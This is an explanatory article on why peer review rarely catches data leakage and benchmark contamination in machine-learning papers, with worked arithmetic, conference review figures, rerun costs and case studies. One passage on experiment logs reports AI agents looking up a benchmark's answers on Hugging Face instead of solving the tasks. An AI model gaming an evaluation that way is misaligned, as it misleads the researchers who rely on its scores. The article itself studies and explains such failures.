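# Limits of peer review in detecting data leakage and benchmark contamination in machine-learning papers

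## How test data reach a model, and what a reviewer is given

In peer review, a few researchers who had no part in a scientific paper read it, criticise it and advise a journal editor or conference chair whether to publish it. In machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples, a paper usually rests on a score, such as the percentage of test questions that the model (the trained program) answered correctly. That score is evidence of ability only if the model had no access to the test questions beforehand. Data leakage is the general term for failures of this condition. Benchmark contamination is the form of leakage that affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them on text from much of the public web.

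### Training, tuning and test sets

A researcher who wants to predict which patients will develop high blood pressure starts with records of patients whose outcome is already known and divides them into three sets. This division is called the data split. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the records in the training set. The researcher uses the tuning set, which many papers call the validation set, to make choices about training, such as how large the model should be or when to stop. The researcher sets the test set aside until those choices are final, then measures the model's performance on it, ideally only once.

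Models are tested on separate records because they can memorise the ones they were trained on. A program that stored every training record would score 100% on those records and be useless for a new patient. The paper's claim is about new patients, and the test set stands in for them.

The tuning set exists because choosing among models is also a way of learning from data. Suppose a hundred models guess at random on a test of a hundred yes-or-no questions. On average they get 50 right, but the best of them will typically get about 62. If a researcher picks that model and reports its score, the margin above 50 is due to luck. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of research on cancer biomarkers, lists tuning on test-set performance as one way test data leak into training.

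In a modelling competition, an outside organiser withholds the test set until the end, so keeping it separate doesn't depend on the contestants' discipline. Most scientific papers have no such organiser. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* that the researcher usually has the whole dataset while building the model, and that leakage often starts at this stage.

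### Three families of leakage

Data leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use, especially information from the test set, reaches a model during training or model selection and inflates its score. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship is absent from the population the paper makes its claim about, so the score overstates how well the model would perform there. Their survey found 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and they used it to sort leaks into three families.

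One kind of leakage occurs when training and test data are not cleanly separated. Sick patients are often rare in medical records, so researchers "oversample" them, adding copies or synthetic variants to give the model enough cases to learn from. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same record end up in both the training and test sets, and the model is tested on records it has in effect trained on. Oversampling is harmless if it is done after the split and only to the training set. A reviewer who reads only "we oversampled the minority class" cannot tell which was done.

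Another family of leakage comes from features (input variables) that the model would not legitimately have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted hypertension using blood-pressure drugs among its features. Someone already taking the drugs is trivial to classify, and for a new patient the information would not exist yet. Spotting this depends more on medical than on statistical knowledge, so Kapoor and Narayanan did not try to subdivide the family and instead want authors to justify each feature.

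In the remaining family, the test set does not represent the cases the paper makes claims about. One study used tissue images to predict gene mutations in new patients, but different images of the same patient appeared in the training and test sets. The score therefore measured performance on patients already in the training data. This family is the most loosely defined, and it also includes test sets that leave out hard cases. Earlier writers did not count these as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because they also lead to overestimated scores.

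### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a test set that its makers share so that everyone can measure models on the same questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Publishing the questions also puts the answers on the web, where developers collect training text. Benchmark contamination is the form of leakage in which a language model's training data included items from a public benchmark, or close copies of them.

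Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe four ways test data reach a model. Developers scrape repository files that contain the benchmark itself. They also scrape blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that preserve the structure of the benchmark's problems. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on question-and-answer collections that contain benchmark-like material. Some developers deliberately add test items to the training data to climb a leaderboard.

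A developer can search the training text for runs of words that match the benchmark and delete them, but this misses reworded items. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Angulo and colleagues also use "contamination" more broadly. They count a model as contaminated if it trained on the documents used to write the questions, or on reports of an event it must predict. They also count a model that has trained on so many questions of one pattern that it can answer a new one without reasoning, and one that finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. They argue that a private test set protects only against the test items themselves getting into the training data.

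Contamination differs from the medical examples in who can check for it. The researchers with the blood-pressure records made the split themselves, so they could open the file and find any duplicates. A benchmarking study is a paper whose main result is a comparison of many models on one or more test sets, and the researchers who write one usually trained none of those models. Many of the models are closed, meaning that a company offers them only through its own service and does not disclose their weights (the internal numbers) or training data. Probing such a model from outside cannot establish that its training data did not overlap with the test set, and Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry under "contamination" is often "unknown". A reviewer can ask about overlap, but the researchers may have no way of answering.

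### The arithmetic of an inflated score

The size of the effect follows from a weighted average. Let *c* be the share of test items that the model saw in training, *a* its accuracy on unseen items and *m* its accuracy on seen ones. Then

reported score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*

If a model saw a fifth of the test items in training, and gets 95% of those and 60% of the unseen items right, its reported accuracy will be 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.67. This is seven percentage points higher than its accuracy on unseen items. In general, the inflation is *c*(*m* − *a*), where *c* is the fraction of test items seen in training, *m* is the accuracy on those items, and *a* is the accuracy on unseen items.

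A reviewer cannot tell from the reported accuracy of 0.67 whether the model had seen any of the test items. A model that had seen none of them could get this score, but so could a weaker model that had seen about 38% of the test and has an accuracy of 0.50 on unseen items. The score depends on three unknowns: the model's accuracy on unseen items, the share of the test it had seen, and its accuracy on that share. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by using the answer key.

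A seven-point gain is enough to reverse a ranking. An uncontaminated rival with an accuracy of 0.64 is four points better than the model above, but the results table would show it three points behind. If the same fifth of the test had leaked to every model, and each answered 95% of that fifth correctly, the ranking would stay the same but the gaps would shrink. Models with true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80 would be reported at 0.67 and 0.83.

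The formula simplifies by treating seen and unseen items as equally hard. If the questions that people copy most often online are also the easy ones, *c*(*m* − *a*) overstates the inflation. The formula suits contamination and duplicated records better than it suits the blood-pressure drugs, which distort the whole test.

### From submission to decision

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and two of the largest are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 24.52% of them. In 2020, it received 9,467.

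The steps differ little from one large conference to another. NeurIPS (2026) sets out its own in the *Main Track Handbook*, and NeurIPS (2026) gives the dates in the reviewing guidelines for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which ran on the same calendar:

1. Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, the website that hosts the process. Reviewers must not try to find out who wrote it.
2. Reviewers bid on papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign them, usually three or four to a paper. ICML sets a minimum of three high-quality reviews.
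3. Each reviewer writes a criticism of the paper and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6. In 2026 the review period ran from 29 May to 25 June.
4. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes an initial meta-review, which tells the authors what they most need to address.
5. The authors respond, in up to 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results but may not revise the paper or upload files. A week of discussion among authors, reviewers and area chair follows, then a week without the authors.
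6. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection and goes through the decision with a senior area chair. The program chairs, who run the whole process, have the last word.

In 2025 NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs for its 21,575 papers, or about 13 papers for each area chair. After the author response, some area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected those papers despite high ratings. But the program chairs say growth makes the process noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and too few reviewers know fast-growing topics such as language models. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end the exchange with authors, while staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

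The review form also allows a light reading. Reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and under NeurIPS's definitions, a reviewer can be "fairly confident" (level 3) without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

### What the reviewer receives

The code, data, model outputs and logs behind a paper are its artifacts. Very few of them need to reach the reviewer. These were the rules for the main track of NeurIPS in 2026:

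| Material | Does the reviewer get it? | Must the reviewer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, with up to nine pages of main text | Always | Yes |
| Technical appendix | If the authors wrote one | No |
| Author checklist of 16 questions | Always | Yes, as one factor in the evaluation |
| Code and data, in a ZIP file of up to 100 MB | If the authors choose to send it | No |
| Logs and the model's answers to each question | Almost never | No |
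| The data on which a language model trained | Almost never | No |

ICML's *LLM Policy* similarly requires reviewers to read the entire body of the paper, but not necessarily the appendices or supplementary material.

The paper template of NeurIPS (2026) includes a checklist on which authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and a sentence or two of justification. One question is whether the paper specifies its training and test details, including data splits, but none is about whether the parts of the split overlap or whether test items were in a model's training data. Authors who have not noticed a leak can truthfully answer yes on data splits, reproducibility and error bars, because a leak in the data or code produces the same high score every time someone runs the experiment. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a more specific form, a "model info sheet" with 21 questions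 on which authors must argue, for each type of leakage, that their model is free of it.

Code would show more than the paper does, such as whether oversampling came before or after the split. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit it, but reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it is missing, unless code is central to the contribution. A reviewer may ask for it during the discussion, and the authors may then send the area chair an anonymous link. Even with the code, reviewers may lack the time or money to run it.

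Reviewers in the Evaluations and Datasets track, which receives many benchmark papers, get more than this. NeurIPS requires authors in this track to make any new dataset available to reviewers at submission, except in rare cases of restricted access. They must also provide code if the main contribution is reusable software. For benchmark papers, the guidelines direct reviewers to assess whether the authors have dealt with "saturation or overfitting", but do not mention contamination by name. A reviewer in this track may well have the complete test set. Finding contamination by direct comparison also requires the model's training data, however, and for a closed model the reviewer and area chair do not have it, and usually the authors do not either.

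## Why a reviewer cannot rerun a benchmarking study

A reviewer who doubts a results table could in principle run the same models on the same questions and compare the scores. For a typical benchmarking study, this would cost thousands of dollars, take weeks, and reveal almost nothing about contamination.

### What one results table costs

An ordinary study might compare 20 language models on 15 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the researchers would ask every model each question three times. That makes 20 × 15 × 1,000 × 3 = 900,000 answers, or 45,000 per model.

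Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists the same prices as Astra's. OpenAI listed a much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50.

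Suppose that five of the 20 models cost as much as Astra, five as much as Sol and ten as much as Luna, and that the average question is 500 tokens long. The bill then depends mostly on how much the models write:

| Average answer | Output tokens in total | Cost at standard prices |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens (a brief answer) | 180 million | about $3,400 |
| 2,000 tokens (some written reasoning) | 1.8 billion | about $24,000 |
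| 10,000 tokens (long reasoning) | 9 billion | about $116,000 |

The five expensive models account for 78% of the cost in every row. Researchers who can wait for their answers could roughly halve the bill by using batch processing, which OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* prices at 50% of the standard rate.

For hard questions, even the figure in the bottom row can be too low. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 difficult academic questions. At that rate, 45,000 answers from this one model would cost around $40,000.

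The cost of a rerun also depends on a setting that a paper may not mention. Claude Fable 5.1 has five "effort" levels, which control how long it reasons. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the same tests at each level, the model wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest and 143.7 million at the highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66. A reviewer who knows the model but not the effort level can't predict the cost to within a factor of ten, or tell whether a different score means that something is wrong.

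Published costs are in the same range. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Its 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, compared with less than three cents per answer in the middle row of the table. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), that money paid for only one run of each combination of model and agent software. Ndzomga calls such costs a barrier for independent researchers and small labs. He puts the median cost of testing one agent across the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800, but the most expensive run on a single benchmark cost $2,829.

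Computing time is a smaller problem. According to the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model produces about 62 output tokens per second. It would need almost 17 days to complete its share of the middle row if it answered one question at a time, but a researcher who sent 20 questions at once would have the answers within a day.

The human work takes longer. Setting up a single agent benchmark could take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it. Question-and-answer benchmarks are simpler, and free software already runs many of them. If a reviewer needs half a day for each of the 15 benchmarks, plus a week to get access to 20 models, match the paper's settings and check the scoring, the total is about 100 hours.

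### What a smaller rerun would find

A reviewer could rerun only part of the study. At the middle row's answer length, one run of one expensive model on one benchmark would cost about $84. This could expose an invented score, a mistake in the scoring program or a number copied into the wrong column. Running a random hundred of the thousand questions would cost about $8, but the margin of error would be around nine percentage points either way, which is larger than the seven-point inflation in the earlier worked example.

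Some ways of shortening a benchmark work better than drawing questions at random. Ndzomga kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, particularly for agents built with unfamiliar software. The method is therefore more useful to someone maintaining a leaderboard than to a reviewer checking a published score.

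But neither a full nor a partial rerun exposes contamination. The inflated score would simply come back, and the reviewer might trust it more.

Logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did, can contain better evidence. After paying for the runs in their own study, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs. They discovered that data leakage had invalidated the results of one of their agents for TAU-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, and they dropped that agent from their analysis. They also found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. A reviewer who had only the accuracy table would have seen no sign of either problem.

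The study's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, too many for a person to read. At the prices above, reading them once would cost about $250 with GPT-6 Luna and about $5,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Searching logs can therefore be much cheaper than rerunning a study, though reviewers rarely receive them.

### Checking a data split

Anyone who has the data can easily check how it was split. Suppose a hospital dataset contains 10,000 scans, five from each of 2,000 patients, and the paper's only description of the split is "we split 80/20 at random".

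"We split 80/20 at random" is true whether the researchers assigned individual scans or whole patients to the training and test sets. If they assigned whole patients, no patient has scans in both sets. If they assigned scans individually and each patient has five, the chance that a test scan's other four are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. For the remaining 99.8% of test scans, the model trained on at least one other scan of the same patient.

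It also gives no information about time. A model that will predict next year's cases should train only on records older than the test records. In a random split, about half of the training records are, on average, later than any given test record.

To check for exact duplicates, a reviewer needs the records themselves and a list of which ones went into the training and test sets. A program can compute a short fingerprint of every file and find matches within minutes. Finding near-duplicates, such as a cropped copy of the same scan, requires comparing 2,000 test scans with 8,000 training scans. An ordinary computer can make these 16 million comparisons, but someone has to decide how similar two scans must be to count as duplicates and look at the doubtful pairs.

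Shared patients and later-dated records are even easier to find with patient codes and dates, but hospitals often remove or scramble both before sharing data, to protect privacy. When the authors do have them, a table of record numbers, patient codes, dates and set assignments for all 10,000 scans would take up less than a megabyte. It would easily fit within the 100 MB that NeurIPS allows for supplementary files, though the scans might not. Yet a sentence such as "we split 80/20 at random" can satisfy the NeurIPS checklist.

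### Obstacles that money does not remove

A closed model may have changed since the authors tested it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name and web address. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could by default supply, under one name, versions of a model compressed to different degrees. Companies also retire models. GPT-4.1 was among the nine models in their 2025 study, and by November 2026 OpenAI listed the version dated April 2025 as due for withdrawal.

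Some scores combine the work of two models. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass certain questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this happening on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If Anthropic adjusts the safeguards, a reviewer who repeats the test may be measuring a different mixture of the two models.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) forbids reviewers to share any information about a submission with anyone, including language models that the conference has not approved. Read literally, this prevents a reviewer from rerunning a study that introduces a new benchmark, because the reviewer would have to send the benchmark's unpublished questions to the companies whose models the study tests. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026)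 are stricter for papers about benchmarks and datasets. They forbid reviewers to use any language model or AI agent in the review process, which also rules out the $250 search of the logs.

Authors and reviewers must remain anonymous to each other, so they cannot simply arrange access to restricted data. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, point out that signing a licence agreement could reveal the identity of either party. A hospital may not be free to grant access to medical records at all. Reviewers also cannot buy the training data of a closed model, whatever their budget.

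### How much time reviewers have

Reviewing is unpaid, and graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of it (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). *Global State of Peer Review*, a 2018 survey across the sciences by the reviewer-recognition service Publons, reports a median of five hours per review. The rerun estimated above would take about twenty times as long.

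Reviewers also have several papers to read. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference. About 23,000 passed its compliance checks and went to reviewers, nearly twice as many as the year before. The organisers tripled the program committee to 28,000 members, according to Verma, and each reviewed paper got at least two human reviews and one written by AI.

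ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language technology, grew almost as fast within a few months. The figures come from ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026):

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 |

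At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 papers per reviewer. Reviewing 4.8 papers takes roughly 24 hours at the Publons rate. To keep the May cycle on schedule, the organisers required people who had submitted papers to do more reviewing.

*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) argues that growth is the main reason reviews have got worse, and that incentives add to the problem. Reviewers usually face no consequences for careless work and get little credit for careful work. Topics also change quickly. On average, 17% of the 20 most common research keywords at a major AI conference change each year, so even specialists meet unfamiliar methods.

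NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Two committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. In both years, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers.

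These experiments measured agreement about acceptance, which involves taste as well as correctness, so they don't show how often reviewers miss errors. But they suggest that catching a leak depends partly on luck in which reviewers a paper gets. If one reviewer in ten would open the code and recognise the problem, a paper with four reviewers would have a 66% chance of getting no such reviewer.

### What conferences ask for

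Most large machine-learning conferences, like NeurIPS, encourage authors to submit code but let reviewers ignore it. Hicsonmez and colleagues include the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the main computer-vision conferences in this group. They find ICML's rules ambiguous, because the availability of code counts towards the decision but reviewers may choose whether to look at supplementary material. They write that in practice, reviewers who open the code mostly browse it for details missing from the paper.

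When authors do send code, NeurIPS expects the programs for both training and evaluation. The programs should ideally run as delivered, but authors may explain why they don't, for instance because the experiment needs special hardware or paid software.

The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets goes further by requiring authors who submit no code to justify this in writing, even where code is optional. Reviewers must then decide whether the paper has enough detail to assess its claims without the code. For benchmark papers, NeurIPS also suggests that reviewers ask, "Could another team re-run the benchmark from this paper?" The question concerns the clarity of the description, so a reviewer can answer yes without running anything.

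ACL Rolling Review requires a checklist that is much like the NeurIPS one in its coverage of data splits. It asks authors to report the number of examples and the details of the training, tuning and test sets. ICLR instead encourages a free-form reproducibility statement. A paper can comply fully with either venue's policy and still contain data leakage.

Some venues do require code. VLDB, a leading database series, requires it at submission. So does the security conference ASIACCS, though it allows exceptions for valid reasons and did not evaluate the code in 2026.

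### The dispute over compulsory code

Many data-splitting errors occur in a few lines of code. The training code would show a reviewer whether oversampling came before or after the split, and which features went into the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues list other faults that can go unnoticed in a paper, such as training on unlabelled test data, using the test set to decide when to stop training, and leaving difficult cases out of the test.

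Much of this code remains unavailable even after publication because sharing it is voluntary. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to examine the links and repositories of papers accepted at five large conferences between 2021 and 2025. In both 2024 and 2025, about half of NeurIPS papers had training or test code available. But the share with training code, where a leak in the data split is most likely to be visible, fell from 47% to 36%. The researchers say their method slightly overcounts papers with code.

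One argument against requiring authors to share code is that they already have a reason to, since papers with code get more than twice as many citations on average. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation and that sharing has stalled anyway. They also summarise a more basic objection from the researcher Chris Drummond, who argues that reproducibility is not essential to science and that a code requirement would reduce acceptance decisions to narrow technical criteria.

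A reviewer with five hours cannot properly examine code that may have taken months to write, and running it may require many powerful processors. AI agents that rerun papers could reduce this work, but someone would still have to judge what they find. A strict rule requiring researchers to share code and data would also shut out some whose companies forbid disclosure or whose experiments depend on licensed software or private patient data.

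Hicsonmez and colleagues have limited sympathy for the companies. They argue that secrecy gains a company only a little time if its paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. A common compromise is to release the finished model and the code that runs it, but not the code that trained it. This is little help against leakage, because outsiders mostly still can't tell which data went into training.

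Requiring researchers to submit code would give reviewers evidence about split errors that they now often lack, if the conference assigned someone to read the code. A small table of record numbers, patient codes and dates would catch some of the same errors with much less work, and scrambling the codes and shifting the dates could protect the patients. Requiring code would do very little to reveal contamination, because researchers who run benchmarking studies rarely have the models' training data.

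Hicsonmez and colleagues consider compulsory code unrealistic for now and propose a lighter check. Authors would submit their experiment logs, the model's outputs and the scoring program, and a reviewer would confirm that these produce the numbers in the paper. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, rerunning a short scoring script took about five minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. The check would catch arithmetic and reporting mistakes and make invented results harder to pass off. But it does not fully prevent data leakage, as they acknowledge, since a model trained on the test set can have genuine logs and a correctly calculated score.

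## Hit songs and rescue gestures: leaks with signs in the paper itself

Some leaks are visible without code or data, because the paper describes the faulty step or reports inconsistent scores. Studies of hit songs, premature birth and drone rescue were all published with such signs.

### Ten thousand songs made from 24

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak, 2023) reported 97% accuracy in telling hit songs from flops using listeners' heart data. The researchers played 24 recent songs, 13 hits and 11 flops, to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. Commercial software converted the heart data into a measure called "immersion", which is supposed to combine attention and emotion. The researchers averaged immersion across listeners, so each song became a single record with a few numbers.

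A simple statistical model using two of these numbers classified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops correctly. Merritt and colleagues considered 24 records too few for machine learning, so they generated 10,000 synthetic records with the same statistical pattern, more than 400 for every real song. A model they trained on half of the synthetic records scored 97.2% on the other half.

The training and test halves came from the same 24 songs, so the test measured whether the model could classify variants of songs it had already trained on, while the paper's claim was about new songs. The researchers checked for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general pattern. They repeated the test with ten different divisions of the data and ran the model on the 24 original songs, classifying 23 correctly. Neither check could expose the problem, because all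 the synthetic songs were made from those originals.

The results section held another clue. The final model was a weighted combination of several methods, and 98% of the weight went to one that labels a record by finding the most similar records in the training set. Such a method scores much higher when the training set contains near-copies of test records, but Merritt and colleagues attributed its success to non-linear relationships in the data.

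A Princeton University group that included Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed the data, which the authors had released. When the group corrected the error and tested the models on the original songs, accuracy was little better than chance. Accuracy on the synthetic data could reach 100%, probably because either half of it contains enough information to reconstruct the original 24 records. The corrected figure is rough because there are so few songs that each is worth four percentage points, but it does not support a claim of 97%.

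The journal received the manuscript from Merritt and colleagues on 3 February 2023 and accepted it on 9 May, after two reviewers had read it. The reviewers had the decisive evidence in the methods section, which states that the model was trained on half of the synthetic data and tested on the other half.

The Princeton group nevertheless complains that the paper's description made the leak hard to spot. The paper uses the words "neural" and "brain" 70 times but "heart" and "cardiac" only five times, which suggests much richer data than a few heart-based numbers per song. Merritt and colleagues also didn't supply the code needed to reproduce their analysis. The complaint about the description is fair for the data, since 97% looks less surprising to a reader who imagines detailed brain recordings. It is weaker for the split, because the abstract mentions the synthetic data and Merritt and colleagues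 acknowledge near the end that their model "might have overfitted the data".

Scientific American's *Can Your Body's Response to Music Predict Hit Songs* quoted outside researchers who doubted that immersion was a valid measure or that the result would generalise, but none of them mentioned the split. One of the study's authors told PsyPost, in *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs*, that the high accuracy made them confident the results would replicate. The Princeton group announced its finding in the AI Snake Oil blog post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, alongside a 32-item reporting checklist for authors, reviewers and journals. The journal's page for *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* later showed about 60,000 views and no correction or retraction notice at the top.

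### The same mistake in predicting preterm birth

Generating synthetic records before the split had already misled researchers in a small medical field. They were trying to predict premature birth from electrohysterograms, which record the electrical activity of the womb. Many used the same public dataset of 300 recordings, 262 from term pregnancies and 38 from preterm ones. A model that always predicted a term birth would be right 87% of the time, so researchers often added synthetic preterm records to balance the two groups.

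Several groups reported almost perfect predictions. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the methods of 11 such papers and could not reproduce the high scores. They concluded that the scores most likely came from adding synthetic records before splitting the data into training and test sets.

The reviewers of these papers did not always have a clear description to go on. In one of the 11 papers, the authors wrote that they had increased the number of preterm records to 244, but not whether they had used the synthetic ones only for training or also for testing. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, found the likely answer in the printed scores. (Kovács had also worked on the study with Vandewiele.)

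The paper reported that the model caught 91.39% of preterm cases, classified 97.33% of term cases correctly and had an overall accuracy of 94.47%. Overall accuracy is the average of the other two figures, weighted by the number of cases of each kind, so a reviewer could make a first check with a calculator:

- With the 38 real preterm records, (38 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733) / 300 = 0.9658.
- With 244 preterm records, (244 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733) / 506 = 0.9447.

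The second result matches the reported accuracy to four decimal places, so 206 of the 244 "preterm" cases in the tests (84%) were probably synthetic.

The shortcut is not conclusive because the study averaged its scores over five rounds, each testing the model on a different fifth of the data, and the mix of cases may have varied between rounds. Fazekas and Kovács therefore used a program to check all 918 ways the numbers of preterm and term cases could have varied across the five groups. None could have produced the printed scores from the original 300 records, but the program found an arrangement that could when the data were oversampled to 244 preterm records. A misprint would also make the scores inconsistent, but would be unlikely to make them fit the oversampled data so well. The software for this test is free and needs only the numbers in the paper.

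### Six people and a drone

In *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep Learning* (2021), Liu and Szirányi trained a model to recognise ten gestures, such as waving for help, through a drone's camera. Software reduced each person to a stick figure with 18 points, and the model classified these figures. It scored 99.47% on the training data and 99.09% on the test data.

Six members of the researchers' laboratory performed all the gestures, which yielded 9,869 examples. The paper says only that 90% of the data were for training and 10% for testing, not whether the two sets contained different people. A rescue drone will mostly meet strangers, so a test on people in the training data would give little evidence of how well it would work.

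Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, argues that the same people must have been in both the training and test sets. Holding out one of the six people would put about 17% of the data in the test set, not the 10% that Liu and Szirányi used, so Varga concludes that they must have split individual video frames at random. Varga calls the overlap "mathematically unavoidable". That is slightly too strong, because one person might have contributed only a tenth of the examples, and Liu and Szirányi don't report how many came from each person or describe the split as random. But a split by frame is much more likely.

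Varga also points out that the learning curves, which plot the model's performance after each pass through the training data, are almost identical for the training and test sets. The confusion matrix, a table of which gestures the model mistook for which, shows almost no mistakes. Varga would expect more errors on people the model had not seen, because their build and way of moving differ.

Another of Varga's clues, that the test curve runs slightly above the training curve, is weaker. Keras, the software used in the study, averages training accuracy over a whole pass through the data while the model is still improving, but measures test accuracy at the end of the pass. A small advantage for the test set is therefore common in sound experiments too.

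Liu and Szirányi state in their paper that they kept the version of the model with the highest test accuracy, so they used the test set for tuning. With nearly a thousand test examples and 50 versions to choose from, this probably added less than a percentage point to the reported accuracy. The overlap in people between the training and test sets could have had a much larger effect, but its size is unknown because Varga didn't rerun the experiment.

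### Asking language models about the gesture paper

Varga gave only the learning curves to three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.1). Varga prompted them to act as deep-learning experts and determine whether the curves showed signs of data leakage or of training and test sets that were not independent. All three said the curves did.

In a second test, described in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws* (Varga, 2026), six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5) received the whole paper and the same prompt. The prompt was to act as a data scientist and "determine whether the procedure is free from data leakage", paying particular attention to the evaluation protocol, the confusion matrix and the learning curves. All six responses reported leakage and listed the overlap of people between the two sets as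 a main cause.

The models were less reliable on details than on verdicts. Only GLM-5 pointed out that the researchers had chosen the model by its test accuracy, although the paper states this outright. Kimi and GLM-5 both gave the wrong number of examples (8,869 and about 9,669). Claude read the accuracy curve as reaching about 97% after the first pass, while Gemini read it as starting at roughly 50%.

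Varga describes the test as blind because the models did not see the earlier critique. But the prompt named the flaw and listed the places to look for it, which a conference review form usually doesn't do. The test shows that a reader looking for leakage can find it in this paper, but not that the models would have raised the problem in an ordinary review.

It also gives no false-alarm rate, because Varga used only one paper and had already concluded that it was flawed. A model that answered "leakage" for every paper would have done just as well. Suppose that one submission in ten has a leak, and that a model catches every leak but also flags 30% of the sound papers. It would flag 37 of 100 papers, and 27 of those warnings would be false. Agreement among six models doesn't rule out a false alarm, since they have probably learned the same textbook warnings and could make the same mistake about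 a sound paper. Varga acknowledges the limits of a single case and does not treat the models' answers as proof.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

None of these signs proves a leak, and a paper can have a leak without showing any of them if the mistake is only in the code.

- A near-perfect score on a small or noisy dataset is a reason to read the description of the split again. Some tasks really are easy, though, and a leak can also produce an ordinary score. When Merritt and colleagues used the same synthetic-data method on only the first minute of each song, their model scored 74%, which would alarm nobody.
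- Resampling or generating synthetic records before the split is the most direct sign. Authors don't always describe their steps in the order they carried them out, however, so a reviewer may suspect a sound study or trust a faulty one. It helps to compare the size of the test set with the number of real cases: Merritt and colleagues tested on 5,000 records but had only 24 songs.
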